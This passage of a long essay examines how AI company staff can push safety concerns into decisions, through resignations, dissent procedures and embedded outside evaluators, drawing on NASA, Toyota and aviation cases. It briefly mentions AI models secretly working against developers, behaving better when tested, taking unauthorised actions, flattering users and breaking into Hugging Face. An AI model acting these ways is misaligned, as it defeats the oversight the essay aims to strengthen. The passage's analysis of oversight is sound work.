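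Former employees can organise too. In 2025 a group of them asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its non-profit's control of the company. These officials had formal authority over the decision. Fortune reported that both had to approve OpenAI's restructuring before it could secure a $40 billion investment in full. In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. Other groups had also lobbied for this, so the former employees can claim only part of the credit.

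### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon used social media to announce his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

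Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to ask whether to carry on or "call for different conditions", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were. He blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind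 soon posted their own warnings.

Much of this had happened in private. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. On the Thursday, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

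Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices. Altman promised the same, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

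On 30 November Amodei announced more steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. More than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, were moving to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

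### What the pressure changed

Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, so his resignation clearly prompted their statements. It is much harder to show that he or his colleagues caused the companies' commitments.

Amodei was moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. In June Anthropic had argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary, and in July Amodei signed the employees' letter. In his September essay he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He didn't mention staff pressure as a reason, though a chief executive might be reluctant to admit to it. Four days is also a short time to write 3,800 words and agree to let in outside evaluators. Coxon may have hastened the essay or made it blunter, but Anthropic had probably started work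 on the commitment earlier.

The July letter's influence is easier to see. Amodei used its title, "Pacing the Frontier", for his plan and linked to the letter's website. But he had signed the letter himself, so this doesn't show that employees changed his mind.

The training delay also began before the announcement. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, already said that the company had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model from theft. A spokesperson mentioned the delay again in Mills's article of 24 November. Publication of the fears in that article therefore can't have caused the delay, although employees had been expressing similar fears for months. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

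There were other pressures too. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, politicians were calling for investigations, and the Hugging Face break-in had frightened people across the industry. A public commitment to safety may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is not a clean measure of what investors thought of the delay.

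A better test of staff power is whether executives did something they had opposed, as Google's managers did in 2018. In 2026 some employees wanted their companies to pause development, but they got only a delay to one training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

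Even that is hard to verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies promised them full employee-like access and have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets.

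### Staying or leaving

People who stay know what is happening inside the company and can influence the many small decisions that come before a release. If they leave, someone less careful may take the job. Some safety work is also hard to do anywhere else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. An outsider could criticise Claude's character but would have much less chance to shape it.

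The best objection is that this argument can justify staying for ever. Hirschman observed that the worse an organisation's behaviour becomes, the more its worried members may feel they must stay to prevent something worse. A company can also listen politely to a few known critics and carry on as before, while their presence reassures everyone else. An engineer can guard against staying too long by writing down in advance what would make them leave and giving a copy to a friend who works elsewhere. One such condition might be that the company releases a model that has failed the company's own release criterion.

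People who leave stop contributing to work they think is dangerous, and can object without worrying about their next performance review. They may also find a more useful job. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the same time as Coxon, saying that companies were underinvesting in safety, and planned to work on independent evaluations. Leaving can also affect the company that a person joins or turns down. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He has a reason to believe this, since he heads the company that won these recruits. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which could mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

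Hirschman's argument against leaving is that the company loses the people most likely to object. Those who leave also lose access to its systems, so their warnings gradually go out of date. Coxon's resignation did not silence his colleagues, at least at first, but he had 100 million readers and resigned after a summer of alarming incidents. Most engineers who resign will have neither advantage, and their managers may simply replace them.

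Engineers therefore have the strongest case for staying when a release depends on their safety work, because they can still affect the decision. The case is weakest for engineers who mainly make models more capable, because they speed up the work they fear and may have little say in how the company uses it. Coxon, who researched how to train models, was closer to the second group, while Hubinger and Marks were leading safety teams.

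## Company structures that help concerns change decisions

Resignations and open letters work best when many people are alarmed at once, which is rare. Other industries, often after a disaster, have created permanent ways for one worried employee to affect a decision. They gave workers the right to stop a job, paid for independent reviewers, required written answers to dissent, protected people who report mistakes, or let outsiders judge whether a product met its release criteria. AI companies have copied parts of these structures.

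### The cord above the assembly line

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who finds a fault, or can't finish a step in time, traditionally pulls a cord that runs above the line. A board lights up to show where the problem is, and a team leader comes over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station, typically within about a minute, and then stops unless they have solved the problem and the leader has cancelled the alarm. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas a Toyota worker's alarm stops the line unless someone shows that it can safely continue.

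The best-known test of this system took place in Fremont, California, where General Motors (GM) closed a failing car plant in 1982. Managers there had almost never let the line stop, leaving defects for others to repair later. The plant reopened in 1984 as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with mostly the same workers. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, wrote in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best within a year. The cord alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Toyota also brought new training and a commitment to avoid lay-offs. Job security presumably also makes people more willing to stop a line.

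GM tried to introduce the system at its plant in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, but copying the equipment failed because managers and workers there didn't trust each other enough, according to a 2010 episode of the radio programme This American Life. Workers can also pull the cord only for problems they can see. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion for misleading customers about floor mats and sticking pedals that could make its cars accelerate, and an assembly worker would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

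No leading AI company has published a rule that gives every engineer this kind of stop authority over a release. The closest equivalent comes from running large websites. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), written by Google engineers, describes an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If the limit is one failed request in a thousand and the service exceeds it, the team stops launching new features until reliability recovers. Nobody has to persuade a manager to stop the launches, because everyone has already agreed to the rule.

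An AI company could set a similar budget for actions that its agents take without permission. This budget would be harder to enforce because an agent's unauthorised actions may go unnoticed, whereas a website can detect failed requests. A company that searched less carefully would find fewer unauthorised actions and so appear to be within its budget.

### Reviewers who do not work for the project

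On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers who studied the film couldn't tell how bad the damage was, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three separate requests for images.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, tried to find out from colleagues who needed the pictures. She couldn't find anyone with a formal requirement for them and cancelled the request without asking the engineers assessing the damage. One of those engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an e-mail calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. NASA later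 concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but possible if it had discovered the damage within about a week.

NASA already had safety staff, but the board found that they depended on the shuttle programme for money and had been mostly passive during the mission. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs and the sole power to approve exceptions to technical requirements. NASA eventually adopted a version in which engineering, safety and medical specialists work alongside a project but answer to their own superiors. If they disagree with the project manager, the dispute goes up both chains of command.

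An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Unlike the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch, he knew which experts disagreed and why.

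Reviewers like these can fail if they get all their evidence from the project they review, so their budget should pay for investigation as well as meetings. If a reviewer could have ordered photographs of Columbia's wing, the engineers would not have needed Ham's approval.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

A safety team at an AI company investigates concerns by running experiments, which takes computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years.

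Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing several unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it anything close to 20 per cent. That August, Sam Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But this pledge covered safety work in general, so it no longer gave one team a budget to defend.

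Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise, the computing power it promised would have become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. Suppose it had secured 100 units in July 2023 and so promised 20. If its total then tripled every year, those 20 units would be about 7 per cent of the total after one year and 2 per cent after two, even if the team used them all at once. Promising a share of each year's computing power would have avoided this. The later pledge has a different weakness, which is that almost any research that makes a model more reliable can count as safety. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would let an outsider check either promise.

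A better promise would name the team, define the share, and give someone outside the product organisation access to the accounts. The company could also let the team use its share without asking permission for each experiment.

### One safety team or safety staff everywhere

OpenAI's decision to spread the Superalignment researchers among other groups has some merit. Safety staff who sit with a product team know the system well. They also hear about plans while the plans are still easy to change, which many of the ethics specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed did not.

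Safety staff who report to a manager waiting for a launch have the conflict of interest that the Columbia board criticised. A central safety team can hire specialists that no single product team could justify hiring, notice when several products have the same fault, and keep its members' pay and promotion from depending on launch dates. But it can end up reviewing summaries written by the product teams instead of the products themselves.

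NASA's compromise, in which specialists sit with the project but report elsewhere, seems better than either extreme. After its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP announced a similar arrangement, with safety staff who work in its operating units but answer to a separate division. An AI company could let a safety engineer attend the product team's daily meetings while the head of safety sets that engineer's pay. The product manager can still make the job unpleasant by leaving the engineer out of conversations, so the arrangement works only if the engineer has the right to see the team's documents and test results.

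### A dissent that must get an answer

Both Rocha and the engineers who objected at OpenAI lacked a procedure that forced someone to engage with their argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, has one for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with an official position on professional grounds can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel then studies the opinion. Its members were not involved in the original decision, and the employee can nominate candidates for one of the seats. The panel gives its findings to a senior manager, who must make a decision and explain it in writing. The employee can appeal, and can ask the NRC to publish the case.

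In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes from newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014 and then his appeal, but it gave him a technical answer that other experts could read and criticise.

The procedure can be slow. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, warned about cracks in the tubes of steam generators. A committee of the NRC's expert advisers did not review his arguments until 2001, when it agreed with some of them. An AI company may replace its main model several times in one year, so an answer that took even six months would come too late.

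Formal protection doesn't remove the fear of reprisal. A 2018 NRC study of reprisals found that some staff who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it. Managers can follow the procedure and still resent the person whose concern gave them the extra work.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's process is equivalent to a panel that has to deal with the engineer's evidence. OpenAI's Compliance reviews mainly check the decision process and have no published deadline. Anthropic comes somewhat closer because its chief executive sees staff criticism of the Risk Report, but the published procedure doesn't seem to entitle critics to a reply.

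The panel would take a modest amount of staff time. Suppose a company receives 20 formal dissents a year, and three reviewers spend two weeks on each. That is 120 weeks of work, or two to three full-time jobs, at companies that employ thousands. To be useful before a launch, the panel would have to give a provisional answer within days. For example, it could tell the engineer who found the file-deleting bug that the evidence is good enough to switch deletion off until the panel finishes.

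### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Dissent procedures suit people who think someone else is wrong. But many dangers are first discovered when someone makes a mistake, and that person has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then started a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

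A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove the person's name from the account and send back the part of the form that identifies the person. They warn the industry about urgent hazards and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

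People have sent the system more than two million reports, so they have clearly come to trust it. That total doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is.

ASRS has no power to make anyone act. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found from voluntary safety reports that, between 2011 and 2024, a helicopter had set off a collision warning in an airliner near the airport at least once a month. The helicopter route was still open at the time of the collision.

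The closest practice at AI companies is the "blameless post-mortem", which is common in software. After a failure, the team writes down what happened and what to change, assuming that everyone meant well and acted on what they knew. These documents usually stay inside the company. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, so it leaves out most near misses that nobody outside the company has heard about.

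Blameless reporting would matter most for engineers who discover their own mistakes, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet or giving an agent the wrong permissions. Jasmine Wang says she was dismissed after she opened an executive's e-mail by mistake and immediately reported it, which is the kind of outcome such a system should prevent. OpenAI says there was more to the case, but an engineer who has read her account and not OpenAI's evidence may decide not to report a similar mistake. An industry-wide system would need a host like NASA, with technical knowledge and no power to punish, and the companies would have to promise not to try to find out who filed a report.

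### Release criteria and the people who apply them

Medical researchers have long let outsiders judge whether an experiment should continue. In a large drug trial, a board of independent doctors and statisticians sees the results as they arrive, while the company usually doesn't. The board compares the results with limits that the researchers wrote down before the trial began.

In December 2006, the board for a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's most important new heart drug, found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in a similar-sized group not taking it. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. The board recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so within a day or so and abandoned the drug, after spending about $800 million on it.

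The board could only advise Pfizer, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much the same formal power. But Pfizer could hardly have refused the board's advice, because it came from outsiders with no stake in the drug, the limit was already in writing, and regulators would have learned of a refusal. At AI companies, the people who judge safety concerns are mostly insiders.

| Company | Who judges the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
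|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025, reaffirmed in May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic (policy version 3.4, July 2026) | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board. It and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports in advance |
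| Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | Councils of senior staff | A governance body that must accept the safety case | Not set out in the framework |

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two executives, and an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named these councils and one at Google as possible reviewers of plans for dangerous models. The September version was less specific about which body decides. Outsiders can't tell from it whether a council has ever refused a release, or what Google's chief executive could do if one did.

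Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is a co-founder and leads much of the company's safety work. This gives him the standing to argue with the chief executive, which a junior compliance officer wouldn't have. But he presumably also has a great deal of money in the company, and a medical board would exclude him for that reason.

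Companies can also change the criteria. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully doing so, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic said it had defined the dangerous capabilities for the fourth level, but it had dropped the promise to define the early warning signs too. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule written before anyone knew what the models would be like, but the rule is meant to restrain the same company that revises it.

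Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, people in a race can easily talk themselves into cutting safety work a little short. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had fairly little to lose by waiting at the time.

Outside review can help with judgments that a written rule leaves open. METR examined what Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said about AI doing AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text. An engineer at the company who shared a reviewer's view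 would find it much easier to argue for once the reviewer had published it.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm during internal use months earlier, and too narrow, because the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

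The alternative is to let evaluators work inside the company for months. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories only. METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction.

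Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, needs permission to publish. Another evaluator, a division of the consulting company Accenture, has an obvious conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models.

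OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, logs and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
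| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Results on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

This is less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but notes that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists that kind of check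 among the purposes of embedded evaluation.

By early December Apollo Research was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Evaluators who see only that part may be unable to tell whether the model would work against its developers. OpenAI argues that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

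Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and can take disputes there, a right that could matter a good deal to engineers. OpenAI's leadership normally briefs that committee, so this gives the directors a second source of information. Like any second route past the same managers, it helps most if the assessors reach their judgment independently.

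### What redactions remove

The first big test of publication rights came on 5 November, when METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous year's rate. METR had spent about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff, in a project separate from the embedded team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which relied on redacted evidence.

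McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for redacting a recipe for faster training, but it would be much weaker for redacting evidence that a company had ignored a warning. An evaluator's right to say that something is missing helps readers tell which kind of material was redacted, if the evaluator is willing to use it.

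An evaluator may also soften a report without any redaction. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in over six days at OpenAI. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

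Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had often deferred too much to the banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, later said that the New York Fed had dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas an AI company can end its arrangement with METR.

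### Whether engineers can speak to them freely

Engineers could help assessors more than any document could by telling them which test everyone distrusts. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The excluded categories still apply, so this doesn't permit engineers to share customer data.

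OpenAI's rules are tighter. Assessors at Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who wants to tell an assessor that managers are hiding a problem would first have to let the company know about the conversation.

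Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it makes an executive's remark in a meeting harder to publish than a fact that leaves a record, such as a skipped test.

Tomek Korbak's dismissal probably discourages people further, whatever the real reason for it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI choose whom the assessors talk to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but this argument is hard to answer. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but they could do so by binding the assessors to secrecy and listing forbidden topics, without choosing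 whom the assessors talk to.

### Would a veto slow everything down?

Many executives would object that if anyone can stop work, someone always will. They would be right if every engineer had a permanent veto. If each of 500 engineers independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a given launch, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and the company would almost never launch anything.

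People can also use vetoes for reasons other than safety. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single member of the Polish–Lithuanian parliament could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed members to do so, and for long periods parliament got very little done. An engineer with a veto might similarly stop a rival team's launch out of resentment, or a military product for political reasons while calling it unsafe.

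Toyota keeps stops short and responds to them quickly. Suppose only the 30 engineers who work on a model could pause its launch, for one day, while someone outside the product team investigated. With the same 1 per cent error rate, there would be an average of 0.3 mistaken pauses per launch, delaying it by about a third of a day. If pauses caught a serious fault in one launch out of 50, the company would lose 15 days for each fault it caught. That is far less than the nine months for which Uber's fatal crash stopped its road tests. OpenAI took only a few days to undo GPT-4o's flattery, so pauses to catch a fault like that would be worthwhile only if the company also counted the harm to users.

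A one-day pause also offers little to someone who wants to abuse it. The company can require a written reason, refuse a second pause on the same grounds, and notice if one engineer keeps stopping the same colleague's work. It shouldn't punish people for pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, because engineers would then wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

The objection is more convincing against a permanent veto, because an engineer who sees one test may not know what harm a delay would do, for example to hospitals waiting for a security fix. Someone has to be able to overrule the engineer, as Griffin overruled his two most senior experts in 2006. But he had to do it knowingly, with their objections in writing and a reason why the crew could survive if they were right.

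## Checking whether a company listens to its engineers

Written objections and replies leave a record that other people can examine. A board member can order managers to produce it, and a regulator or outside assessor may be able to demand parts of it. A job candidate will rarely see any of it but can ask about the objections and replies.

### Five records to ask for

| Record | How to measure it | How a company could game it |
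|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | Number a year per 1,000 staff, by team and channel | Count routine bug reports to look open, or relabel concerns as "questions" to look safe |
| Time to a reasoned answer | Days until the person gets a reply that deals with the evidence | Reply quickly without reasons, or leave unanswered concerns out of the average |
| Changed decisions | Share of concerns that led the company to do something different | Credit a concern with a change that managers had already planned |
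| Delayed releases | Number, length and reason | Describe an ordinary delay as a safety delay |
| What became of those who spoke | Jobs, pay and ratings a year later, compared with similar colleagues | Leave out people who resigned, or wait 13 months to punish someone |

A company's average answer time can mislead because it leaves out concerns that were never answered. If a company receives ten concerns, answers six in five days each and never answers the other four, its average is five days, which looks excellent. A board member would learn more by asking what share were answered within 30 days, which in this case is 60 per cent.

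A low share of concerns that change a decision isn't necessarily bad, since many concerns are mistaken. A share near 100 per cent would be odd, and might mean that engineers raise only the concerns they know managers will accept.

A board shouldn't tie managers' bonuses to any of the five records, because a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it (Goodhart's law). The board would do better to pick ten cases at random, read the original concern and the reply in each, and phone the people who raised the concerns.

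### Why a low count proves nothing

Amy Edmondson, then a researcher at Harvard, expected hospital units with better leaders to make fewer drug errors. Her 1996 study covered eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Separately, staff rated their managers and how well their units worked.

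Hospital units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of the study. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days.

Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. In support of this, the correlation between coaching and error rates was 0.79 for errors the investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them. For errors they also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the ratings, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking matched the error rates closely, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt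 a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. The better-led units may actually have made more mistakes, although how sick their patients were did not explain the pattern. Her results also don't show that openness makes patients safer. Montgomery and colleagues' *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025) reviewed nine studies of whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. Only five found a significant link, and all five findings came with qualifications.

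Still, the study shows why a board shouldn't take few hotline reports as a good sign. Voluntary reporting can miss nearly all problems. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an independent review found about 1,000 medication errors for every one staff had reported, according to *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*.

### Two invented companies

Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 people and build similar coding agents. In one year, staff at Company A raise 40 concerns, and 12 of them change a decision. Staff at Company B raise three, and none changes anything.

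Company B's managers acted on none of the three concerns raised there, but this is only weak evidence that they are less responsive than Company A's. If they also acted on 30 per cent of concerns, the chance that they would act on none of three is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The difference in the number of concerns raised, 40 at A and three at B, is far too large to be luck, but it has several possible explanations.

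| Pattern | What it could mean | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A: 40 concerns, 12 changed decisions | Engineers speak up and managers listen | The 12 changes removed real dangers, and the people who spoke are doing well a year later |
| A | The company is careless, so there is a lot to object to | Customers and outside testers also find many serious faults |
| A | The company counts trivial matters | The case files are mostly about things like spelling mistakes in manuals |
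| B: 3 concerns, no changed decisions | There are few problems | Outside testers find few too |
| B | Engineers and managers settle problems informally | Code reviews and team messages show the fixes |
| B | Engineers are afraid, or don't know where to go | Engineers knew about serious problems and told nobody who could act |

The most useful additional record is a list of problems that someone found without relying on staff reports, like the chart reviews in Edmondson's study. Suppose an assessor spends a month at each of two companies, A and B, and finds 20 serious problems at each. Engineers at A had already raised 14 of them, and engineers at B had raised one. B has as many serious problems as A, but its managers hear about far fewer of them. If the assessor had found only two problems at B, its low number of reports would be much more reassuring.

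The assessor should then ask B's engineers, in confidence, which of the 20 they already knew about. If they knew about 15, they are keeping quiet, and B needs to find out why. If they knew about only one, B's tests are missing the problems, and a better hotline won't help. A company can game this check by steering the assessor away from its worst systems or by choosing whom the assessor interviews, as OpenAI largely can with Apollo Research.

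If the people who raised concerns at Company A do badly afterwards, the company should also explain why. Suppose 40 people raised concerns, and a year later ten of them have left, compared with only 12 per cent of similar colleagues. At that rate, you would expect fewer than five of the 40 to leave, and the chance of losing ten or more is about 2 per cent. Company A might be acting on concerns while punishing the people who raise them, in which case next year's count of concerns will probably fall. Or those people may already have been unhappy and more likely to leave. Their exit interviews, and their performance ratings from before and after they spoke up, would help to show which. At Company B, where only three people raised concerns, a percentage would be meaningless, so a director should find out what happened to each of them.

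### Surveys of AI companies' staff

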